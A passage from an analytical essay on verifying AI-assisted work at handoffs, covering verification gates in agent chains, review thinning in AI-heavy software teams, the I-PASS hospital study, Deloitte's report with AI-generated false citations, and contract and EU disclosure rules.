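The difference between 58.4% and 16.2% is far too large to be due to chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens.

### Timing or the power to correct

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the end check only flagged errors after the last agent had finished and so could not reduce the number that survived. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check must therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

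A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back. In the detection test, the number program still found 67.1% of the errors after the fourth agent, so an end check with this ability could probably have removed many of them, though more work would have had to be redone. The result of Xie and colleagues is consistent with this, since their screening achieved almost nothing once it could no longer block.

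The gates also had reference answers. A company that already knew the right figures would put them in the report and wouldn't need a gate to check them. The closest thing in practice is a source the gate can consult, such as the register of certificates. A gate without such a source is more like GPT-4o, which missed 28% of the errors even in the researcher's text.

Every error was a number planted just before the first gate. This placement favours the first gate, which could not have caught a mistake that the analyst or writer made later. The errors were also large. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test changes below 5%, which a gate with a 2% tolerance would be more likely to miss. Number matching also would not settle the question about the data centre.

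The study gives good evidence that gates can remove most numerical errors from a simple chain when they have the right answers and can make corrections. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking early.

### How far the gates overlapped

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. At least one gate flagged 76.9%. In numbers, the first gate flagged about 261 errors and all three together 266, so the later gates found only about five of the 85 that the first had missed. If the gates had caught errors independently, they would together have caught

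1 − (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) = 89.4%.

Singh and Pawar multiply the same three escape rates to predict that 10.6% of errors would survive, but the measured figure was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to numbers that the agents had reformatted or rounded. This is consistent with the overlap between the gates. All three used the same method, so if one couldn't match a number, the next would often fail to match it too. Multiplying escape rates therefore underestimates how many errors get through a series of similar gates.

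The third gate's escape rate of 89.3% is also easy to misread, because it counts all 346 planted errors, and only about 85 of them were still in the text when it reached that gate. The gate flagged 37, so it may have caught more than 40% of the errors that reached it. The rate is therefore weak support for Singh and Pawar's claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative.

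Nor do the catches alone show what each gate contributed. The next table gives the share of planted errors still present after each agent.

| After | No check | A gate at each handoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0 points |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 22.0 points |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 41.3 points |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | 44.5 points |

Only half of the final difference had appeared by the time the analyst finished. Most of the rest appeared after the second gate, although that gate found hardly any new errors. It may have repeated warnings that the analyst had ignored, or the first gate's warnings may have taken effect late. Singh and Pawar recommend paying for the first gate before the others, but they never ran the chain with only the first gate, so the experiment can't show what that gate would achieve alone.

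### What the gates cost

In 87 of the 266 flagged cases (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but a later agent did not carry the correction forward, so the report had a gap where the right number should have been. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm, and the gates added about 0.9 seconds in total.

The output quality score fell from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with the gates. The scorer judged only whether a report was consistent and had no access to the right answers, so a fluent report with a false figure could outscore a correct one with a gap. Some of the fall may also be noise. Reports with the end check scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check, even though the end check changed nothing in them. That difference is larger than the 0.23 by which the gated reports scored below the unchecked ones.

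Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value directly. In a handoff record, software could also withdraw the old claim, enter the corrected one under a new identifier, and have the next gate confirm that the new claim arrived. Then the sender of a corrected report would not have to trust a model to follow an instruction.

Checking output with a model can cost much more than matching numbers. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common kinds of model check, such as having a model criticise its own answer or having two models debate. Applying one such check to a single output multiplied that output's cost by up to 53.2, and some checks made the answers less accurate.

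### Where to put a gate

Ro and colleagues also planted faults, but at every position in more than 100 workflows, with over 15,000 recorded runs. Faults in the last step harmed the final result most, then faults in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least harm because later steps often corrected them, though steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable. If money is short, their method checks the last step first, then the first step, and then the middle steps with the most inputs. The agents in these experiments ran mainly on a small model, and agents running on larger models might recover from faults differently.

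This seems to contradict the advice to start with the first gate, but the two studies measured different things. Singh and Pawar measured how easily a detector finds an error that was there from the beginning, while Ro and colleagues measured how much damage a fault does at each position. The checking rule needs both. A late check detects a smaller share of errors, but there may be more errors to detect, since every step can add its own. With GPT-4o's detection rates, and the same loss and cost at both points, a check after the last agent is worth more than one after the first if the error rate has grown by a factor of more than

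72.0 / 50.9 ≈ 1.41.

An error rate of 5% at the first handoff would have to exceed about 7.1% by the last.

Errors do not always accumulate. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over chains of three agents, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Unlike the agents in Singh and Pawar's chain, later agents saw the original prompt and all the earlier outputs, which may have helped. However, the scores for each model match the scores for each position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always last. The fall in unsupported content may therefore reflect a difference between models more than any benefit of passing work along.

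Waiting is cheapest when a check can recognise an error however late it comes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, in which each step had a 4.9% chance of error. After a set number of steps, a program checked the result and, if it was wrong, sent the model back to the last correct point. With a check that cost as much as one model call, checking every four steps was cheapest. At four times the price the best interval was eight steps, and at 16 times the price it was a single check at the end. When errors are rare and checks fairly cheap, the best interval is roughly

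√(cost of a check in model calls / error rate per step).

The program in this test always had the right answer, so the only downside of checking later was having to repeat steps. A claim that becomes harder to check as people rewrite it needs to be checked earlier.

Fixed checks of the certificate's hash, fields and blockers take so little effort that they can run at every handoff. Checks that take more effort belong at the handoff from procurement to the security team, while the buyer can still answer questions, and just before the program releases the order, because nobody can stop it after that.

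### Urgent exceptions

Sometimes work can't wait for a check. Ro and colleagues let the next steps start while the check runs in the background, and undo them if it finds an error. This works only for reversible steps, but in their programming tasks it cut the average time until the final checked result by 48.7%.

The choice between waiting and going ahead depends on three amounts. Let D be the cost of the delay and R the cost of undoing the step. The company pays for the check either way, and it has to undo the step only if the check finds an error, which happens with probability p × d. Leaving false alarms aside, going ahead is cheaper if

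D > p × d × R.

With an 8% error rate and a 70% detection rate, a step that costs $300 to undo has an expected cost of $16.80, so it makes sense to go ahead while the check runs in the background if waiting would cost $50. If undoing the step costs $2,000, the expected cost is $112 and it is better to wait. If the step can't be undone, a background check comes too late to help.

An exception needs its own entry in the record, stating who allowed it, for which action, why, until when, and who will finish the check. The review status stays "unreviewed", because urgency doesn't make a claim better supported. The person who wants the work done quickly should not grant the exception, and if a blocker is still open, the exception should need approval from someone with authority over the risk the blocker describes.

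Suppose the company wants the new payroll service running by Friday, but the supplier still hasn't confirmed the data centre. If the supplier offers a trial without an order, the head of security could let staff try the service with invented employee data. They can delete everything if the certificate turns out to cover the wrong building. The company holds off loading real salaries and bank details, because nobody can take back leaked data. It follows the fallback in PR-147 and keeps its current payroll service for another month.

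## Making the standard hold inside an organisation

PR-147 is a useful record because one buyer took the time to fill in four entries. But the buyer's company may place hundreds of orders a month, and the people who prepare them are busy. If a policy only asks them to attach a record like this, they will probably stop doing it after a few weeks. To make the practice last, the company has to change the tools and duties around the handoff so that sending work without a record is harder than sending it with one.

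### Building the record into existing tools

Buyers already request orders through purchasing software, so the record belongs on the order request screen, not in a separate document. The software can fill in most of the record, but it should not submit a request until the buyer has completed the other four entries: the evidence, the confidence, the review status and any blocker.

Each handoff also needs a named owner on both sides. If a request goes to the security team's shared inbox, every analyst can assume a colleague has read the record. Assigning it to one analyst makes that person responsible for it, and naming the buyer tells the analyst whom to ask.

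The analyst must also have the right to send the work back. A junior analyst who returns a senior buyer's order the day before a deadline takes a personal risk, and may prefer to guess a missing entry. The policy should therefore state that returning incomplete work is part of the job and that the sending team is responsible for the delay.

Software teams have taken this furthest. Services such as GitHub let a project's administrators protect the main version of the code, so that nobody can merge a change until it meets set conditions. Common ones are:

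- a set number of people other than the author have approved the change;
- they include someone responsible for the affected files;
- automated tests have passed;
- nobody has changed the code since the approvals.

The merge button stays inactive until a change meets the policy's conditions, so developers don't have to remember them. A reviewer can also block the change by requesting corrections. The service records who approved which version, whereas kernel developers type their review tags by hand. This record shows only that someone clicked "approve", not that they read the code.

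### What Amazon did after its outages

Early in March 2026, failures on Amazon's shopping site left customers unable to check out or see prices. The *Financial Times* reported, citing an internal email by senior vice president Dave Treadwell, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the rule as already in force. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, included both the report and the company's denial, and Amazon has since published a statement calling reports of new approval requirements false. The sign-off rule is still disputed, so other companies shouldn't cite it as established practice.

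A second measure has somewhat better support. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that this applied for 90 days to roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that it included documenting changes before deployment. These accounts also rest on internal documents, but Amazon did not dispute them in its statement.

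A sign-off for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers admitting that they used AI, but extra checks on critical systems apply to every change, whether or not they used it.

Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A source entry giving the wiki page's name and last edit date might have warned the engineer. AI's overall role is less clear, because an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and Roytburg reports that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

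### The I-PASS study

The best evidence that a standard handoff improves results comes from hospitals and doesn't involve AI. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied residents (doctors in training) in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The residents used I-PASS, a fixed order for handing over a patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what they heard so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding at once.

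Each hospital measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched medical records and incident reports for possible errors, and residents reported others in daily surveys. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
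|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Length of a spoken handoff, minutes per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm fell by 30%, or one fewer preventable injury for about every 71 admissions. The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

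The study had no control group, and The Hospitalist (2015) points out that a before-and-after design can't establish cause. Something else may have improved care over the same period, but this is less likely because the hospitals started at three different times and unpreventable harm hardly changed. If the patients had simply been less ill, unpreventable harm would probably have fallen too. Still, only six of the nine hospitals had a significant reduction in errors, and medication errors did not change.

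The form was also only one part of the programme. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and practised in a one-hour simulation, and senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback. Each hospital ran a campaign with posters and a logo. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government agency, attributes the improvement to the residents' very high engagement. The study can't separate the form's effect from that of the rest of the programme, so a company that copies only the form has no reason to expect a 23% reduction.

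### Whether the improvement lasts

Later studies suggest that a form can stay in use long after its introduction, but they offer less evidence about harm. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine targeted elements had improved 18 months after the programme began, but rates of readmission and urinary infection did not change significantly. These outcomes may depend on much besides handoffs, so the result doesn't contradict the 2014 study, but it does show that a hospital can fill in its forms much better without measurable benefit to patients.

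*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a quality-improvement study by residents, identifies maintaining compliance as the programme's most evident weakness. The paper also cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. This supports putting the fields into software people already use, as seven of the nine hospitals in the 2014 study did.

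The programme's value outside training hospitals is less certain. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that researchers still need to establish whether it lasts among more experienced doctors. An audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), found improvements in every element of the handoff, but listed weak policy, poor data and a lack of monitoring as obstacles to lasting change. A company with no one to observe handoffs would probably also struggle to make improvements last.

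### Default values left in place

A required field can be worse than an optional one if the form comes with an answer already filled in. Suppose 30 of 100 summaries have been verified against the source, and one in five senders never changes the review status.

If the default is "verified", 14 of the 70 unverified summaries go out with the wrong status (70 × 0.2). The receiver then sees 44 summaries marked "verified", of which 14 (32%) are not, and this mistake can cause an order to be released. If the default is "unreviewed", six of the 30 verified summaries go out with too weak a status (30 × 0.2), and no unverified summary goes out with too strong a status. Rechecking those six unnecessarily costs at most $360, at $60 a check.

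A form should default to the weakest value, or start blank and block submission until someone chooses a value. People in a hurry will still learn which answer clears the warning, so choosing "verified" should open two more fields, for the evidence and the date of the check. Falsely entering "verified" then takes more effort than truthfully entering "unreviewed".

### Approvals without reading at a company with 802 developers

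*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement. By a cautious estimate, AI use raised an individual developer's output about 1.5-fold, with company-wide changes accounting for the rest.

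The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
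| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the growth in code that passes without human review. If the growth in volume and the review shares start from the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the beginning there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Most of the extra load therefore went into approvals that left no record of what the reviewer had looked at. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the change carefully and found nothing to say.

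Review thinned for everyone's code, and not because reviewers were easier on AI. Changes labelled as AI-authored got about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other work in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

A wider sample shows a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Excluding pull requests from accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still formally reviewed most of them. But between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines fell by 54% on changes with no detectable AI use and by 64% on changes with detectable use. Part of the decline may reflect longer changes, because regular contributors were submitting far more code.

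### What flat merge and revert rates can show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. A manager might conclude that the missing human reviews had been unnecessary.

The merge rate can't support this, because reviewers who refuse less will merge more, whatever the quality of the code. Reverts are better evidence, since they come after the merge. But a developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a fault:

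reverted share = share of changes with a fault × share of faults that somebody notices and undoes.

The share of changes that developers revert can stay the same while faults increase. It is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and undo half of the faults, but also if 6% are faulty and they undo a third. With fewer people reading the code, it is plausible that a smaller proportion of faults is noticed and undone. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but other work rose faster, so reverts became a smaller share of the total.

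He and colleagues also looked for repairs to AI-labelled changes. After merging one, developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository than after their other changes, but their new features rose by almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data do not show whether a fix touched the same code as the AI-labelled change.

Together, these results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues say they can't rule out other harms, because their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The results also don't show that human review was useless, since AI tools were reviewing 84% of changes by then and may have caught some of what people missed. A company in this position should decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and track the depth of review as well as the number of approvals.

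### Hidden AI use and the cost of admitting it

A source field works only if people fill it in truthfully, and they may have good reason not to. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people who admitted using AI were consistently less trusted, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The people judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors, and the tasks ranged from data analysis to art.

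Disclosing AI use reduced trust however the disclosure was worded, and even when it was mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. In an article, the University of Arizona researchers say that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use later, and that nobody yet knows whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

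For a sender who thinks only of their own reputation, the choice depends on three quantities. Let a be the trust lost by disclosing, b the trust lost by being found out, and q the chance of being found out. Disclosing is the better choice only if

a < q × b.

If people lose twice as much trust when their AI use is exposed as when they disclose it, they are better off disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. In most offices that chance is probably far lower. A ban on AI, like the one at King Features, increases what people lose by disclosing.

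A company can raise q by having software record AI use instead of leaving the decision to the sender. But such logs are incomplete. At He and colleagues' company, 113 developers had no recorded use of the two main AI tools, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the company's AI label. Comparing logs with labels is worthwhile because each records cases the other misses.

Lowering a is harder. Once nearly every record lists a model, as about 90% of pull requests at that company eventually did, the entry no longer singles anyone out. It may also help to put the AI entry beside the review status, so that the receiver reads "drafted by a model, date checked in the register" and not just "AI-generated". Neither idea has direct experimental support. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news articles give about AI use, finds that some disclosures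 leave readers' trust intact, but this may not apply to colleagues, who, unlike newspaper readers, can send work back.

Some loss of trust is useful if it leads the receiver to check an unverified claim. The experiments measured trust in the person, which a manager can help protect by keeping the source field out of performance reviews.

### Measuring truth as well as completeness

It is easy to count how many records have every field filled in. The orthopaedic study is one reason not to rely on that count alone. Another is that a form with a bad default would score 100%. Four other measures are closer to what matters.

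| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failed re-checks | "Verified" claims that fail when someone else repeats the comparison | Both checkers may rely on the same faulty evidence |
| Calibration by team | How often claims marked 90% turn out right | Few claims have a known outcome, and some teams get harder material |
| Return rate | Handoffs that receivers send back | A low rate may mean good records or receivers who don't read them |
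| Exception rate | Handoffs that go ahead before a required check | A low rate may mean that people bypass the gate without recording it |

Re-checks are the most important because they test the claim itself. Someone outside the team should draw the sample at random. If a fraction f of "verified" claims is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to plan audits:

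| Actual failure rate | Sample for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen re-checks a quarter are therefore enough to show that a team's "verified" label has become almost meaningless. Estimating the failure rate takes a larger sample. If six of 60 claims fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%, and even if none fail, it could be nearly 5%.

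The measures are more informative together. If the return rate falls from 12% to 2% and failed re-checks fall too, senders have probably improved. If failed re-checks stay at 10%, receivers have probably stopped checking what they receive. Rewarding teams for a low return rate would encourage receivers to stop checking.

None of these measures shows whether an approver understood what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this at companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, releases that depend on it would stop until somebody could. The auditors would check whether the work was understood when it was approved. Managers could not punish anyone for a poor result.

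No company has yet tried this, and full audits would be far too expensive for payroll orders. A lighter version, which would take ten minutes, is to pick one approval from the past week and ask the approver what they compared with what, and why they accepted it. If they can't say, someone repeats the review.

### Does the paperwork cost more than it saves?

Keeping a full record for every handoff may well take more time than it saves. Suppose a company has 1,000 handoffs a month, and each one takes a person five minutes to fill in the four entries that software can't supply. That comes to 83 hours a month, most of it spent documenting work where an error would hardly matter.

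The better answer is to ask for less when less is at stake.

| Stakes | Example | What a person fills in | Handoffs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal list of certificates | Nothing; the status stays "unreviewed" | 750 | 0 hours |
| Medium | Summary for a decision that the company can reverse | Review status and blockers, one minute | 200 | 3.3 hours |
| High | Releasing an order | All four entries, five minutes | 50 | 4.2 hours |

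This takes 7.5 hours, or 9% of the time. At $60 an hour, a five-minute record costs $5. If it lowers the chance of acting on a wrong claim by one percentage point, it pays for itself whenever that mistake would cost more than $500. A mistake in ordering a payroll service would cost far more than that, and a mistake in an internal list far less.

The I-PASS results also count against the objection. Spoken handoffs took no longer after the programme, and residents spent no more time at the computer. However, training took each resident several hours, and observers and follow-up checks cost money. A company should account for this time and expense when it decides how many kinds of handoff to cover, and could begin with the 50 that matter most. Amazon's reported reset was similarly selective, adding steps for about 335 critical systems rather than everything its engineers work on.

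The person who answers for the risk should set the level for each use, rather than the sender, who saves work by choosing the low one. The software can then display the right fields. If a salesperson later wants to send the internal list of certificates to a customer, that becomes a high-stakes handoff, and somebody has to fill in the missing entries before the list leaves the company.

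## Contracts and laws that bind different organisations

The buyer's company can stop its own salesperson from sending out a list with missing entries, but it can't stop the payroll supplier from submitting an incomplete security questionnaire, because it doesn't control the supplier's software. The two companies also have no common manager to settle an argument about what "checked" meant. If the supplier leaves an entry blank, the buyer can rely only on the contract and the law.

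The supplier may also have good reasons to leave the source or review status blank. A customer who learns that AI did part of the work may ask for a lower price. Prompts and working files can reveal trade secrets or other customers' data, and an entry such as "not checked" could become evidence against the supplier in a dispute. A manager can promise staff that an honest entry won't count against them, but a customer who may later want its money back is unlikely to promise a supplier the same.

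### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Two departments later released their correspondence with Deloitte, so outsiders can compare what each side knew.

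Deloitte used AI for two purposes, but its client had agreed to only one. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said it had proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. The proposal covered the tools, risks and safeguards, and the employment department agreed to it and hosted the tool itself. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house system, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

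The report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. It also misspelled a federal judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | A department official sends Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that includes broken links in the footnotes |
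| 4 July | Date of the final report |
| 22 August | After a journalist's enquiry, Deloitte writes that the errors are limited to the footnotes and reference list, and does not mention AI |
| 27 August | The journalist asks about the judge's quotation |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI tools caused errors in the citations |
| 8 September | The employment department objects that nobody told it AI was the cause, and asks for the last instalment back |
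| 26 September | Deloitte sends a corrected report |
| 14 October | Deloitte's chief executive apologises |

The broken links on 1 July were an early warning, although a typing error can also break a link and nobody has shown that AI broke these. If the draft had included the note "citations completed by AI, not compared with the sources", the official would have had a reason to look for the missing pages instead of asking for the links to be fixed.

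Deloitte's first correction covered only the sources the journalist had asked about. In its letter of 22 August, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte replaced one of the invented books with a real book chapter in six footnotes. It also replaced an article on social security that apparently does not exist with a real one about the office of the information commissioner. A real source found afterwards doesn't show what the original sentence was based on. The question about the judge came five days after the assurance that only footnotes and references contained errors, and showed that the assurance was wrong.

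The corrected report disclosed AI use (Fortune, 2025). However, in its covering letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, Deloitte describes the new disclosure as a record of the agreed work on code. The letter does not mention the tools used on the citations, although Deloitte had confirmed that those tools were a likely cause of the errors. A true source entry can therefore still direct readers to the wrong part of the work.

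Deloitte's accounts of its review also differ. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies but had missed some errors. In the October apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone had read the text without opening the sources. A record of who checked which citations, and against what, would have settled the matter.

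Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price, and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A further corrected version of the report replaced the September one on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

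Fuller disclosure might not have prevented the errors in Deloitte's report on merging three universities, for which the government of Western Australia paid A$166,000. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, relaying *The Guardian*, says the report disclosed that Deloitte had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. The report contained invented references, and in one scenario it added costs of $514 million and $145 million to get $399 million, which is $260 million too low. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* adds that the state demanded the whole fee back and suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months. If these second-hand accounts are right, the state had reason to be careful but no way of knowing that nobody had checked the sums.

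### Five contract terms

A contract can require most of the standard through five terms: required fields, a warranty that their contents are true, a right to reject, notice of later corrections, and access for audit. Australian government contracts already contain parts of each.

The Department of Finance has added a section on AI to its templates for buying consultancy. A buyer can refuse any use of AI. If it consents, the supplier must declare which systems it will use, how, and to what extent. The supplier may then use only approved systems, and it must check their output and "retain detailed records" of their use. These terms cover much of the information about source and some of the information about review status, but they don't require the supplier to send its records to the buyer. A buyer who wants to read the records before accepting the work needs a contract that requires the supplier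 to deliver them. The summary of the new terms doesn't mention confidence.

Consent clauses can be very broad. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* discusses a clause from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency that requires sellers to get written approval before they use AI to provide goods or services. Mallesons notes that this would include a consultant's background research. The clause would also have covered Deloitte's citations. But if a supplier has to ask permission for every minor use, its staff will probably stop asking. It makes sense to approve routine uses in advance and require a separate request for anything that can change a fact, a figure or a source.

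**A warranty that the fields are true.** HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) compares two sample clauses. Under the clause it calls problematic, the provider does not promise error-free work. Under the revised clause, the provider may use AI only with prior written consent and "remains fully responsible for all Deliverables". According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, the Australian government plans a similar clause that will apply "regardless of whether generative AI is used".

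Making a consultant responsible for the whole output is useful, but a warranty about the review record is easier to enforce. A consultant can sensibly promise that a named person compared every citation with its source on a stated date, but not that every statement in a long report is correct. If that check didn't happen, the client can prove the breach without arguing about whether the errors affected the findings, which Deloitte disputed.

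The warranty must also come from the right company. Canadian Accountant reports that the accountants' regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador could not investigate a complaint about a Deloitte report because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP. The record should name the legal entity that gives the warranty.

The contract should let the buyer reject work because its record is incomplete, without first proving that the work is wrong, and payment should wait until the record is complete. The employment department had to argue afterwards that its last payment depended on a report of professional quality. A fixed period for rejection, such as ten working days, protects the supplier from indefinite delay, but the buyer should keep its rights over false entries that it could not have detected in that time.

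**Notice of corrections.** Since May 2023, standard Australian government contracts have required suppliers to report "significant events", including matters that could harm the government's reputation, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). AusTender's *Supplier integrity and notification requirements* says they must do so immediately. Yet Deloitte wrote that it did not consider the errors in its report, or the press article about them, to have a material adverse impact under its contract. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says the Department of Finance admitted that it learned of the errors from the media.

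The weakness is that the sender judges how serious its own error is. A better trigger is a plain fact, such as the discovery that a delivered claim is wrong or that a check recorded as done never happened. The receiver can then decide how much the error matters.

**Access for audit.** Government contracts tend to include audit rights, and Mallesons notes that the model clauses also require sellers to monitor their own suppliers. But Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) objects that the clauses overlook the buyer's role. If the buyer supplies the data and the systems it comes from, the seller may be unable to check the output or keep the required records. In the Deloitte case, the department hosted the tool for analysing code and Deloitte hosted MyAssist, so each was better placed to keep the logs for the tool it hosted. It is more practical to give the duty of keeping records to whoever runs the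 system.

For the payroll service, a short clause could combine the five terms. This wording is invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt it:

1. The Supplier must deliver with each security answer a record of its source, confidence, review status and open blockers.
2. The Supplier warrants that every entry in the record is true on the date of delivery.
3. The Buyer may reject an answer if its record is incomplete, and need not pay until the Supplier completes it.
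4. The Supplier must notify the Buyer within two working days of learning that an answer or entry is wrong.
5. The Supplier must keep the supporting documents for three years and show them to the Buyer, or to an agreed auditor, on request.

The contract should also define the words the record uses, including "valid", which the two sides may understand differently.

### Who bears the cost

The supplier's staff fill in the record, so the supplier pays for it first and will usually try to recover the cost through the price. A government can put the same terms in every contract, so all bidders face the same expense. The supplier of a standard payroll service may refuse to change its contract for a small company, which then has to check the service's answers itself or choose another supplier.

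Without such terms, the receiver still bears much of the cost. After the journalist's enquiry, somebody, apparently at the department, went through Deloitte's citations and marked each as "Accurate" or "Review required". The list for one document runs to footnote 141. Assuming ten minutes per check and A$200 per hour of work, 141 checks would take 23.5 hours and cost A$4,700, about 1% of the contract price.

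A supplier that thinks only about refunds will carry out the check if

cost of the check < chance of being caught × refund.

With a refund of A$97,587, the check pays for itself if the chance of being caught is above 4.8%. If the client could reclaim the full A$440,000, the threshold would be 1.1%. The larger refund gives a stronger incentive to check, though the check was cheap compared with either amount. Deloitte may never have weighed the choice this way, which is a reason to specify the check in the contract instead of relying on the threat of a refund.

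### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, imposes two duties that matter for handoffs. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. This marking duty doesn't cover systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's input. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

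Deployers don't have to label such text if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception doesn't cover deepfakes, although the wording in Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) could give the impression that it does.

Article 50 sets no minimum depth for the review. If Deloitte's report had come under this rule, the firm could probably have argued that its staff had reviewed the text and that someone was responsible for its publication, even though the review missed the invented quotation. Because of the exception, a reader who sees no label also can't tell whether a person wrote the text or reviewed what a model wrote, or who the reviewer was.

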